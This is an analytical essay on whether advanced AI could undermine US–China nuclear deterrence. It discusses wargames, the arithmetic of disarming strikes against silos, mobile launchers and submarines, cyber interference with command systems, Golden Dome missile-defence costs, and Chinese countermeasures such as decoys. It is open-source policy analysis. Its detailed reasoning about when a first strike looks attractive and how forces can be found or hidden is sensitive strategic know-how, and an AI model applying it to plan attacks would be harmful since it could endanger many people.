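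The Heritage Foundation's *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan* describes an exercise set in 2030 in which both sides faced strong pressure to use nuclear weapons, the American-led coalition more than China. The organisers scripted nuclear escalation three weeks into the war, so the exercise cannot show that escalation was likely. The paper also concludes that a nuclear exchange could stay limited, which is hard to reconcile with the CSIS–MIT games, in which three of the seven Chinese decisions to use nuclear weapons led to general nuclear war.

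The two also disagree about munitions. The Heritage participants expected the United States to run short of precision weapons, while Cancian and his co-authors found no sign that running low on conventional weapons led anyone to use nuclear ones. If shortages do create pressure to use nuclear weapons, software that made each missile more effective would reduce it a little, and a larger stockpile would reduce it more.

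Cancian and his co-authors advised Washington to decide in advance what it could offer Beijing to end a war without humiliation, such as terms that let Chinese troops withdraw from Taiwan. In their games, diplomacy did more than nuclear threats to stop China teams from gambling. An American government with a large AI lead might find such an offer harder to make, because it would expect to win without one.

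## Whether AI could find and destroy a retaliatory force

In the wargames that included nuclear weapons, one American team attacked China's nuclear forces, but enough of those forces survived for China to retaliate. Better AI might change that result by helping an attacker find more missiles and submarines or cut their crews off from orders. A government that could count on preventing retaliation would have nuclear primacy and much less reason to fear a war.

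*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argues that disarming strikes were becoming easier before modern AI contributed much. Governments protect nuclear weapons by hardening them (putting them in reinforced silos and bunkers), concealing them and owning many of them. Lieber and Press thought that accurate missiles had largely defeated hardening, that better sensors were making weapons harder to conceal, and that arms cuts since the Cold War had left fewer weapons to hit. The last point does not apply to China, whose arsenal is growing.

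### Silos

Silo locations are known, so the missiles inside depend on concrete and steel to survive a nearby explosion. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, Lieber and Press's summary of their article, estimates that a single warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985. Better navigation and missile guidance have since raised that chance to about 90 per cent.

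If an attacker fired one such warhead at each of 200 silos, about 20 missiles would survive. With two warheads per silo, about two would survive, and with three, the attacker would have roughly an 82 per cent chance of destroying them all. Extra warheads used to be less useful because one that missed still exploded and could destroy or deflect the next. Lieber and Press think accuracy has solved this problem, as Ludvik (2017) explains in *Article Review 88*. On their account, some warheads will still fail in flight, but any that arrive will destroy the silo, so the second matters only if the first never exploded.

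These figures come from unclassified models that assume weapons fail independently. Flight tests can measure the accuracy of one missile, but nobody has ever fired hundreds at once. Assigning three warheads to each of China's new silos would also use more than 60 per cent of deployed US warheads.

AI can add little to an attack on a fixed target. It might help an attacker judge which silos contain missiles, a question on which the Pentagon and outside analysts still disagree, or reassign warheads quickly when a missile fails. The remaining obstacle is time, because a missile from the United States takes half an hour to arrive and China may be able to launch on warning before it does. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) points out that a submarine could fire a missile on a low trajectory that covers 2,000 km in ten minutes. But the silo field at Yumen is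 roughly 1,800 km from the nearest coast, so the submarine would have to fire from waters very close to China.

### Mobile missiles

China and Russia also carry missiles on large trucks. Crews can hide these launchers under nets or bridges, or in tunnels, and move them in short bursts at night or under cloud. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles.

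The idea of using AI for this search is older than that war. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), a RAND report, describes the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, an American research project of the late 1980s. Its software was supposed to turn reconnaissance data into plans for B-2 bombers to attack Soviet mobile missiles, but the AI of the time was not good enough.

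AI now recognises objects in images much better than it used to, and it has more data to draw on. Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States probably collects more satellite, aircraft and signals data than its analysts can read. China also parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives foreign programmers pictures to train software on. Horowitz (2026) adds in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that drones could watch launchers for long periods while algorithms combined several sources quickly enough to track them in nearly real time.

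Armed forces have already shown that software can pick out military vehicles. Finding nearly every launcher in a large country is much harder, because even a small error rate produces many mistakes. Suppose 100 launchers are driving among a million other large trucks, and software classifies 99 per cent of vehicles correctly. It flags 99 launchers and 10,000 ordinary trucks. A second, independent check with the same accuracy cuts the false alarms to 100 but leaves 98 launchers on the list. A third leaves one false alarm and 97 launchers. An attacker could do better by following each launcher from the moment it left its garrison, but would then have to keep all of them in sight.

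The attacker also has to hit the launcher before it moves away. Suppose a launcher can drive at 60 km/h in any direction, and one warhead destroys any launcher within 5 km. Ten minutes after the last sighting, the launcher could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 10 km, and the attacker would need at least four warheads to cover it. After 30 minutes, the radius is 30 km and the attacker needs at least 36. Real launchers mostly keep to roads, which helps the attacker, but doubling their speed would quadruple the area.

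AI can shorten the time between a satellite passing overhead and an analyst reporting a launcher, but not the flight time of the attacker's missile, during which the launcher can move. The attacker therefore needs either weapons that are already close or warheads that can change course in flight. Horowitz doubts that attackers could track and strike every launcher at once, especially when the other side is trying to hide them.

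Lieber and Press supported their argument by analyzing how well sensors could cover North Korea's roads. As Ludvik notes, they concede in a footnote that the results do not apply directly to Russia or China. China is about eighty times as large as North Korea, so the analysis is much better evidence about small nuclear powers than about China.

China's launchers would be far easier to hit in peacetime. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, considers a surprise peacetime attack the most feasible kind, because mobile missiles are then in their garrisons and the attacker would have to search only for a few submarines. The attacker would need little help from AI to find the launchers. But an American president would also have the least reason to risk such an attack, since no war would be under way.

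### Submarines

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that nuclear deterrence would probably survive advances in AI, and they gave more detailed reasons in the interview with 80,000 Hours, published in March 2026. Their strongest example is submarines. Seawater blocks radar, so navies rely mainly on sound to find a submarine at a distance. Only low-frequency sound travels far, the ocean distorts it, and a modern submarine is very quiet compared with the surrounding sea. Nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other.

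AI might find faint patterns by combining sonar with other data. A submarine's steel hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and its movement can leave a small wake on the surface that a radar satellite might detect. A US Navy project called Task Force Ocean tried to assemble ocean data and train software to track targets better than people can.

Pimpale expects much more than this by the mid-2030s. In his forecast, AI makes engineering cheap enough for the leading country to build a large constellation of radar satellites that look for submarine wakes, and other satellites that search below the surface with lasers. He says some lasers can detect a submarine down to 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine the satellites found.

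Light fades quickly in water, which severely limits how deep the lasers can search. Suppose, for illustration, that half the light disappears every 20 metres. A pulse that travels 100 metres down and back would return with about a thousandth of its strength. At 200 metres, only about a millionth would be left, and scattering would reduce that further. A better algorithm can extract more from a weak signal, but only if some of the light returns to the sensor.

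Horowitz writes that the drones would have to be quiet and stay at sea for a long time, but their size limits their power and water makes communication difficult. He thinks watching even the narrow passages that British and Chinese submarines use would take so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to improve as well as AI.

Navies have been able to track missile submarines under favourable conditions. According to the Belfer Center summary, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea during parts of the Cold War. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to the noise of Soviet submarines and partly to geography, since the boats had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. He adds that the advantage was never great enough for a disarming strike.

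The Cold War record is weak evidence about submarines today. Ludvik points out that secrecy kept Lieber and Press from using current data. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that Lieber and Press's article gave no valid technical basis for thinking American missile submarines were becoming vulnerable. Recent evidence has not settled the question. According to Pimpale, researchers have detected submarine wakes by radar only under certain conditions, and the United States plans to launch the first satellite of its own radar constellation in 2028. Nobody has publicly demonstrated that AI can continuously track a modern missile submarine in the open ocean. Winter-Levy cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

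The ocean protects American submarines better than Chinese ones. American submarines can hide in the Pacific or the Atlantic, but China's can all be in port at once, where the ocean does not protect them. At sea, they can stay near home, where Chinese sensors and ships can help guard them, but from there their missiles usually cannot reach the continental United States.

### Command systems

An attacker that could not find every weapon might try to stop the order to fire from reaching the weapons it missed. Lalwani said the American command system consists of more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. Some countries have command bunkers about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. The attacker may already know where these bunkers are, so AI that is good at searching would help little against them.

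AI could be more useful for breaking into computer networks, where its abilities are also easier to demonstrate. Pimpale mentions that Anthropic's Mythos model has found software vulnerabilities. He thinks such a model could help confuse or delay a rival's launch-on-warning system, but he considers hacking it outright unlikely.

AI's ability to find flaws in ordinary software is limited evidence that it could break into nuclear networks, which are probably among the best protected that a government has. Winter-Levy says that governments run several networks on different software and frequencies, and some parts may not be digital. An intruder would probably need access for a long time, and a rival that discovered the intrusion could mistake it for the start of a nuclear attack. The intruder also could not test its malware on the real network. It would have to build a model of a system that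 its rival keeps secret, and errors in the model could make the test results wrong.

Even a successful intrusion might only delay retaliation. A British submarine commander who concludes that an attack has destroyed the country opens a letter from the prime minister, which may contain an order to retaliate. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to allow retaliation after such an attack. Winter-Levy describes it as automatic, but Geist and Lohn report that Soviet leaders seem to have rejected the fully automatic version and chosen one that passed launch authority to officers in the field.

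Delayed orders could hurt China more than Britain, because most Chinese crews need orders to fetch and fit their warheads before they can act on an order to fire. If a cyberattack held up the first orders for several hours, the attacker might be able to strike many of the warheads while they were still in storage.

### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose an attacker has to destroy 100 launchers and has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, five survive. The chance that none survives is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent.

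| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average survivors out of 100 | Chance that none of 100 survives | Average survivors out of 300 | Chance that none of 300 survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 15 | Less than 0.0001% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% | 0.03 | 97% |

Even 95 per cent is hard to achieve, because the attacker has to find each launcher, reach it in time and destroy it. If each of these steps works 98 per cent of the time, the attacker destroys only about 94 per cent of the launchers. Perfect AI tracking would raise the first step to 100 per cent, but the overall figure only to about 96 per cent. The attacker would then have less than a 2 per cent chance of destroying all 100 launchers. To make destroying them all likely, it would also have to improve its weapons and communications.

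The table treats the attack on each launcher as independent of the others, but in a real strike many of these attacks would depend on the same sensors and software. Suppose the attacker's tracking system has a 95 per cent chance of working as intended, in which case the attacker has a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each launcher. In the remaining 5 per cent of cases, the defender has fooled the system and half the launchers escape. On average, the attacker destroys about 97.4 per cent of the launchers.

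An attacker with a 97.4 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers would have only a 7 per cent chance of destroying them all if the outcomes were independent. Because the outcomes are correlated, its chance is 86 per cent. Assuming independence can therefore make a retaliatory force look much safer than it is.

The same assumption can mislead the attacker. Planners who have seen the system work might take 99.9 per cent as the true figure and treat the failures as independent. They would then expect one or two survivors at worst and regard ten as practically impossible, when there would actually be a 5 per cent chance that about 50 launchers survived.

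### How AI could help the hider

AI could help a defender make the attacker's tracking system fail by deceiving it. Geist and Lohn's report describes a series of workshops that RAND held in 2017 with AI researchers and nuclear specialists. At one in San Francisco, a group of mainly nuclear specialists concluded that AI could enable a state to track and target its rival's retaliatory forces. Another group disagreed. It included an expert on generative adversarial networks, in which one program learns to make fakes while another learns to detect them, so that the fakes become more convincing. This group thought that an opponent could fool most learning systems, and that governments would use such methods to hide their launchers.

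Geist and Lohn divided the experts' opinions into three camps. "Complacents" thought the data were too poor and the problem too complex even for advanced AI. "Alarmists" thought algorithms that barely worked would frighten rivals and could fail if a government relied on them. "Subversionists" thought the most important question was whether an enemy could trick the AI.

Edward Geist developed the last of these ideas in his 2023 book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. Lin's (2025) review, *More Data Is Not the Answer*, sets out the book's two reasons why more data may not reveal a hidden force. First, some of the data will be false, so an analyst needs a theory of which data to ignore, and more data of the same doubtful quality cannot supply that theory. Second, the number of possible explanations can grow faster than any computer can check them. For example, there are about a quadrillion ways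 to sort 50 vehicles into real launchers and decoys.

Lin thinks the second argument is weaker than the first because it applies to the worst case, and most battlefield situations may be easier. An approximate answer is also much quicker to compute than the best one and may be good enough. Winter-Levy, too, is unsure that the problem would be too hard for very advanced AI.

Relying on approximation is unusually dangerous in a disarming strike. An attacker that finds 90 per cent of an enemy's nuclear missiles may still lose several cities, though the same rate would be very good against tanks. The defender will also try to create difficult cases for the attacker. Because it knows its own forces, it can simulate an attack to find out which decoys and routes work best, while the attacker has to guess what it will face.

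According to the review in Insight Turkey, Geist imagines "fog-of-war machines" that combine AI-generated fakes with false signals and radar deception. Simple methods may also work. Winter-Levy and Lalwani suggest putting nets over roads, building dummy launchers and playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. A country behind in AI can do all three.

Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts Geist's view with that of Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who think a rival's superintelligent AI could make a disarming strike possible. Neither side has much evidence from real nuclear forces. Horowitz wrote in spring 2026 that there was still too little empirical evidence to judge how AI affects nuclear stability. The history of other weapons gives Geist some support, since air forces responded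 to radar by jamming it and flying low, and missile designers responded to defences by adding decoys. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), Paul Bracken likewise treats mobile missiles and the search for them as two systems that evolve in response to each other.

But defenders can respond only to threats they know about. They can see a new satellite, but they may not notice new software for analyzing images from existing satellites. Winter-Levy acknowledges that one country could make a large improvement like this without its rival noticing, which might leave the rival's forces vulnerable for a time.

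China's decoys would deter an attack only if American leaders suspected that some of the launchers they had detected were fake. If the decoys were so good that American officials did not suspect them, those officials might believe they had found every launcher and attack. China would still be able to retaliate, but deterrence would already have failed.

### How certain an attacker would have to be

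Winter-Levy describes two schools of thought about a strike that destroys most but not all of an enemy's nuclear weapons. Most academic specialists think that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the other 10 per cent would still devastate the United States. American governments have long followed the second school, damage limitation, which treats losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes optimists who go further than the academic specialists and think that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly.

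The earlier example from Kroenig and Trager's model illustrates how high a chance of success the stricter view requires, above about 95 per cent, or 99.5 per cent if failure would be more damaging. To have a 95 per cent chance of destroying all of 300 launchers, an attacker would need a success rate of about 99.98 per cent against each one. For a 99.5 per cent chance, it would need about 99.998 per cent.

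No government could easily know that it had reached such a standard. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 realistic trials without a failure. The United States could practise following Chinese launchers in peacetime, but China would not tell the Americans which ones they had missed, and the launchers might behave differently in a war. Lalwani asks whether a president told that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty would believe it and stake the country on it.

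More accurate weapons could also remove another reason for restraint, the number of people a strike would kill. Lieber and Press argue that attackers could destroy some hardened targets with small nuclear warheads, or even conventional ones, and kill far fewer people nearby. Pimpale estimates that a future strike might kill tens of thousands instead of millions. A lower death toll might make a president more willing to order an attack that was sure to work, but it would not protect American cities from any missiles that survived.

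Leaders could demand much less certainty before striking during a war. Suppose a US strike would leave China with five of its 100 missiles, and China would certainly fire them. If the president put the chance of a full Chinese attack at 0.1 per cent, the expected number of missiles fired at the United States would be 0.1 without a strike and five with one. If the war had raised that chance to 10 per cent, the expected number without a strike would be ten. On this reckoning, striking looks better once the chance of a Chinese attack passes 5 per cent.

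Brodie would have objected that an average is a poor guide here. Waiting still gives the president a 90 per cent chance that no missile comes, and the first five to land would do far more harm than the next five. But a leader who believed that nuclear war was coming anyway might accept a strike that would have seemed mad a month earlier. Lieber and Press expect the temptation to strike to be strongest in this situation, when an enemy threatens to use nuclear weapons during a conventional war.

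Ludvik notes that strong states have considered disarming attacks on small nuclear powers in past crises, usually preferring conventional weapons, but have never carried one out. He attributes this restraint above all to the fear of conventional war, but also to alliances, moral norms and geography. In a war over Taiwan, conventional fighting would already have started, so that fear would hold an American president back much less.

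## Missile defence, countermeasures and the speed of an AI-driven build-up

A disarming strike does not have to destroy every missile if the attacker can shoot down the ones that survive. Missile defence has so far been too expensive and unreliable to count on for this. Pimpale argues that a large AI lead could make it cheap.

### Why defence has cost more than attack

The cost-exchange ratio is what one side must spend to offset each dollar the other side spends. In Pimpale's illustration, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. The United States then has to spend $10 on interceptors for every $1 China spends on missiles, so China can always afford to overwhelm the defence. If the interceptor costs only $100,000, the United States spends ten cents for every Chinese dollar, and building more missiles no longer helps China much.

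The ratio has favoured the side that retaliates because its task is easier. A missile has to reach a city, while an interceptor has to hit a small object moving at about 20 times the speed of sound, launched when and where the enemy chose. The United States has 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, according to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*. They hit warheads in mid-course, as these coast through space. Decoys make their task harder because space has no air to slow a light balloon more than a heavy warhead. If commanders fired four interceptors at each object, one missile carrying a warhead and ten convincing decoys could use up all 44.

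The alternative is to hit the missile in its boost phase, the first three to five minutes, when its engine is burning brightly and it has not yet released any decoys. The interceptor has to be close, and ships and ground bases are usually too far from a launch site deep inside China, so the interceptors would have to be in orbit.

### Golden Dome and Brilliant Pebbles

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a shield, which he later named Golden Dome, against missiles of every kind from any adversary. In May he said it would cost $175 billion and be finished in three years, as SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* reports. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, now expects it to cost $185 billion.

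Guetlein has also narrowed Golden Dome's first aim. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), he said in September that the first stage would connect existing systems to protect against a surprise attack on American leaders or an attack by a rogue state. A second stage would add technologies that are not ready yet, such as directed-energy weapons. The Pentagon wants the first stage to work by the summer of 2028 and the whole system to be complete in 2035, according to officials cited in DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

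The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for American lawmakers, estimated a much higher cost. Its *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) put a system that met Trump's original order at $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Guetlein replied that CBO was "not estimating what I'm building", but the Pentagon has refused to brief CBO on what he is building. Much of the gap probably comes from different assumptions about how much the system has to do. Even the $1.2 trillion version could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack.

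Interceptors in orbit account for about 60 per cent of CBO's total. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes the calculation. Satellites low enough to reach a missile in time cannot stay over China, so most are out of range at any given moment. The United States would need 7,800 of them to have 20 within reach, enough for two shots at each of ten missiles. Each would cost $22 million and last about five years before air resistance brought it down, so keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years would require roughly 30,000 satellites and cost $743 billion.

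CBO's figure of 780 interceptors per missile may be too low for China's newer missiles. Wilkins (2026), in *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome*, cites an American Physical Society estimate of at least 1,600 for a single solid-fuelled missile. Even with two shots at each of ten missiles, and an 80 per cent chance of a hit with each shot, the defence would stop all ten only about two-thirds of the time.

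The Pentagon has not committed to these weapons. Guetlein told Congress in April that cost might keep them out of the final design, according to Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026). Twelve companies are competing to develop them, and Guetlein said in August that all twelve had passed the first ground tests. But CNA's *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports* says officials later dropped five of them from parts of the contest for performing poorly at that stage. Flight tests are due to begin in 2027.

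Lamb and Grego (2026) write in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* that the United States has spent over $500 billion on missile defence in about seventy years, but that no American system has been shown to intercept even one long-range missile under the conditions of a real nuclear attack. They see no prospect of stopping a major Russian or Chinese attack for the foreseeable future. But they note that some experts want a smaller system, and that one possible purpose would be to stop a "ragged retaliation", the few missiles that a country manages to fire after suffering a first strike. A shield too small to stop China's whole force could therefore still worry Beijing.

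The United States has tried to put interceptors in orbit before. Brilliant Pebbles, a 1980s plan for thousands of small interceptors, was part of the Strategic Defense Initiative that President Reagan announced in 1983. The Clinton administration ended the initiative after ten years and $30 billion, according to Reason's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' Estimated To Cost $1.2 Trillion, New Report Reveals* (2026). Pimpale attributes the failure of Brilliant Pebbles to its cost. Rockets have become much cheaper since then, but CBO estimates that launch accounts for less than 5 per cent of the interceptors' cost. Nearly all the money goes on the satellites themselves, which Pimpale expects AI to make cheaper.

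### Whether AI could reverse the ratio

Pimpale predicts that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold. He reasons that AI will automate most intellectual work, which accounts for most of aerospace companies' spending. He cites the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spent 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development, 21 or 22 per cent on administration and sales, and the remaining 31 to 51 per cent on making and launching their products.

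Pimpale also gives the example of a star tracker, a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing. It can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers research and testing, and the maker has to recover that cost from a small number of sales. Defence products cost even more because of paperwork and security clearances, and he thinks AI could do much of that work too.

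These figures support a smaller saving than Pimpale predicts. If AI did all the research, administration and sales for free, the two companies would still bear 31 to 51 per cent of their current costs, so their products would cost about a third to a half as much. A tenfold fall would require them to cut manufacturing and launch costs by about 70 to 80 per cent as well. Some of those costs are for white-collar work, such as quality control, and suppliers could use AI to lower the price of parts. But they also include welding, assembly and raw materials, and Pimpale's forecast does not depend on better robots.

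The star tracker is also weak evidence of how much AI would save in a very large programme. A company that sold 30,000 star trackers could spread its research costs across them even without AI, so AI would save less on each one.

Pimpale's illustration needs an even bigger change than his forecast, because the cost of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. A tenfold fall would bring it to $1 million, the same as the missile, and neither side would have a cost advantage.

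A rougher but more realistic test uses CBO's figures, which work out to about $74 billion for each missile that the orbital interceptors can engage at once. Suppose that one more Chinese missile costs $100 million, an invented figure that includes its warhead, silo and 20 years of upkeep, and that the number of interceptors has to grow in proportion to the number of missiles. The table shows how many dollars the United States would have to spend for each dollar China spent.

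| Fall in interceptor costs | If the defence faces every Chinese missile | If a first strike destroys 90% of them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 743 | 74 |
| Tenfold | 74 | 7 |
| Hundredfold | 7 | 0.7 |

On these numbers, even a hundredfold fall in cost would not let the United States defend itself cheaply against an intact Chinese force. The last column is more favourable because China would have to build ten missiles to have one more survive. Pimpale wants missile defence to intercept the missiles that survive a strike, but the ratio reverses only if AI makes possible both a very effective strike and a hundredfold fall in cost. The column excludes the cost of the strike itself. AI could improve the ratio in other ways, such as making interceptors faster so that fewer are needed, but it could also make China's missiles cheaper.

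AI may save money more easily than time. Engineers can design a rocket motor in software, but they have to build and fire it to find out whether it works. Motor problems delayed Lockheed Martin's Next Generation Interceptor by 18 months (Novelly, 2026, *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says*). AI might have found the fault sooner. It would help less with tests against decoys, because China can hide what its decoys look like or alter its missile tests to mislead software trained on them.

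Manufacturing capacity is another limit. CBO warned that Golden Dome's timetable depends on whether industry can make enough interceptors and radars, especially of the types the United States used up or lost in the Iran war. Launching the satellites looks easier. CBO's figures imply that each satellite weighs no more than about 2.2 tonnes, so a rocket that carried 100 tonnes could launch the first 7,800 in about 170 flights and the replacements in about 35 flights a year. But CBO's low launch price assumes heavy rockets like SpaceX's Starship, which was still in development when CBO made the estimate.

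Finally, a government has to decide to buy the system, and AI does not speed up the votes this requires. The Pentagon asked for about $17.5 billion for Golden Dome in fiscal 2027, nearly all of it from a one-off spending bill. In November, Senate appropriators criticised that approach, proposed about $9.8 billion and demanded an independent cost estimate. According to the American Institute of Physics, the Congressional Budget Office in 2000 described 13 years as the "more traditional" schedule for a much smaller national missile defence. A government that believed it could gain nuclear primacy might move much faster, but it would still have to build and test the hardware.

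### What the retaliator can do

China could respond in several ways while the United States was building. The table gives rough estimates of what each would cost and how long it would take.

| Response | Cost | Delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More launchers and warheads | High | Several years | The attacker may be able to cancel each one for less |
| Decoys | Low | Months for dummy trucks, years for decoys that fly with a warhead | All may fail together if software learns to recognise them |
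| Better hiding, such as nets and faster launchers | Low | Months to a few years | Little help to silos |
| Launch on warning | Moderate | A few years, less if satellites and radars are already working | A false alarm could start a war |
| Attacks on satellites | Moderate | Hours, if the weapons are ready | The other side may think a nuclear attack has begun |
| New delivery systems | Usually high | Often a decade | Hard to test, and sometimes hard to control |

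Some of these responses defeat missile defence more easily than would be expected from the cost-exchange ratio. If China launched 300 missiles on warning, orbital interceptors that could engage ten at once would leave 290 for the other defences. Even the "tens of thousands" of interceptors that Pimpale imagines would not be enough. On CBO's ratio, 30,000 interceptors could engage about 38 missiles, so a strike would have to destroy 87 per cent of a 300-missile force before launch for the interceptors to engage the rest.

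To get past CBO's system, China would need to destroy only the 20 or so of the 7,800 satellites that were within reach of its launch sites, then fire before others moved into place. Guests on 80,000 Hours also suggested attacking satellites to create gaps in surveillance, so that mobile launchers could move unseen. They thought this less likely in peacetime because it would be provocative.

New delivery systems avoid missile defences. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles. A country could also use stealth bombers or smuggle a bomb into a port. Smuggling is cheap, but a government would have to trust a few agents with a nuclear weapon on foreign soil, and discovery could start the war the government was trying to prevent.

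A treaty would cost less than any of these. Pimpale suggests limits on satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for military research. He doubts that the country ahead would sign, because only the country behind would gain. That may be too pessimistic if the United States is ahead and the alternative is a China that launches on warning, since a false alarm would endanger Americans too.

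### Buying time

The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that measures like these only buy time. In its account, mutual vulnerability survived the Cold War because technology improved slowly enough for each side to protect its forces against the next threat. If the United States had suddenly acquired modern intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, it would have been strongly tempted to strike. Very advanced AI could produce jumps of that size. A country without comparable AI could delay a disarming strike for some years, but it could not keep developing new countermeasures. Eventually it would lose its deterrent or collapse under economic pressure.

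The essay is less alarming about China than its general argument suggests. It concludes that even a winning American effort would probably not disarm China, because China has its own AI industry and could use the time it gained to protect its forces further. It predicts that Russia, which has almost no ability to compete in AI, will eventually fall behind, and it describes smaller nuclear powers as even easier to disarm.

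Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that nets, dummy launchers and faster trucks may be enough to preserve deterrence, because the retaliating country only needs to keep the attacker unsure whether a few warheads will get through.

If 5 per cent of China's 620 warheads survived an American strike, and a tenth of those got through the defences, about three would reach their targets. To raise that to ten by building more weapons, China would need about 2,000 warheads. If better hiding raised the survival rate from 5 to 20 per cent, about twelve would get through from the existing arsenal. China can therefore preserve a few warheads cheaply, as long as cheap hiding works. If American software could detect weapons under every camouflage net and identify every decoy, the survival rate would fall for the whole force at once, and China would need another way to protect its warheads. The essay is right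 that a country without good AI would then be in trouble.

How long the trouble lasted would depend on which side could build faster. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written for the American nuclear laboratories, warns that AI may advance science much faster than governments can change their weapons. Construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. A country could therefore gain and lose a lead of a year or two in AI while building a single submarine.

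The same delay slows the attacker, which has to build satellites, interceptors and new weapons. Suppose the United States needs six years to build a system that threatens China's forces, and China notices after one year and needs five more to respond, so it is ready just in time. If AI cuts the American schedule to three years while China's stays the same, China is exposed for three years. If China can instead respond with decoys that take two years, it is ready by the third year and is never exposed.

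A visible building programme is less threatening than its size suggests, because China could watch thousands of interceptors go into orbit and start responding years before they were ready. A secret improvement in tracking software could leave China exposed even if the American lead in AI was short, because the United States could deploy it quickly. To use its lead to build missile defences, the United States would have to stay ahead for most of a decade, unless AI shortened construction as well as design.

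### What a stolen model would change

If China were well behind in AI and then copied the best American model, it would gain much of the design ability that the essay says it needs. It could use the model to design decoys, look for weaknesses in its own command networks and simulate an American search for its launchers.

The model would still need computers to run on. Generous and colleagues think that strategic advantage may soon depend less on scarce experts and more on computing power. They estimate that AI agents could produce and test a thousand new algorithms for one mathematical problem for a few hundred dollars, so some useful work needs few chips. But on a large project, a country with a tenth of its rival's computing power would take ten months to do what the rival did in one. That would be fast enough to redesign a decoy, but perhaps too slow to repair a command network while an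 enemy was searching it for flaws.

A leak would be most likely to restore mutual vulnerability if the American advantage was mainly in software and China could answer it with software or cheap equipment. If the United States had used the leaked model to build a system that finds mobile launchers in satellite images, Chinese engineers could use their copy to work out which disguises would fool it. They might get this partly wrong, because the American system would also rely on secret data and specialised training that the copy lacked. But China would need to hide only some of its launchers, because the United States would have to find nearly all of them to disarm it. The copy could therefore help China protect its deterrent without giving it the means to disarm the United States.

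The leak would help much less if the United States had already used its lead to build hardware. With tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit and sensors tracking its launchers, China might need hundreds more missiles or a better submarine fleet. The stolen model could improve the designs, but China would still have to produce the warheads, build the submarines and train the crews. Its large factories would give it a better chance than Russia, which the essay expects to fall behind unless another country supplies both models and computing power; a leak would provide only the models.

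China's copy would also fall behind as the United States trained better models. A single leak might still be enough if it came early and China used it to make lasting changes, such as more secure communications or launchers that are harder to recognise. It would help less if the United States could use each new model to get around China's latest disguise.

China's repairs would deter an attack only if American leaders knew about them, so China would have to reveal something about how it had improved its forces. Doing so might expose the theft or help the United States defeat the improvements.

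## How fear of a disarming strike changes behaviour before one is possible

China's leaders have to decide years ahead how many warheads to build, how fast to launch them and who may give the order. They base those decisions partly on guesses about American technology. If they overestimate that technology, they could adopt dangerous procedures to guard against a strike that the United States cannot carry out.

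### What Chinese researchers have written

Chris Buckley of The New York Times reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies and interviewed experts and former American officials for an article published on 23 November 2026. The main fear in the studies is that AI will help American forces detect, track and strike China's nuclear missiles faster. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the newspaper that Beijing worries that a weapon could be attacked as soon as it leaves its hiding place or starts to move, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN's report *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？*. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said China had to assess whether the United States might combine AI reconnaissance, precision strikes and missile defence to weaken China's retaliation.

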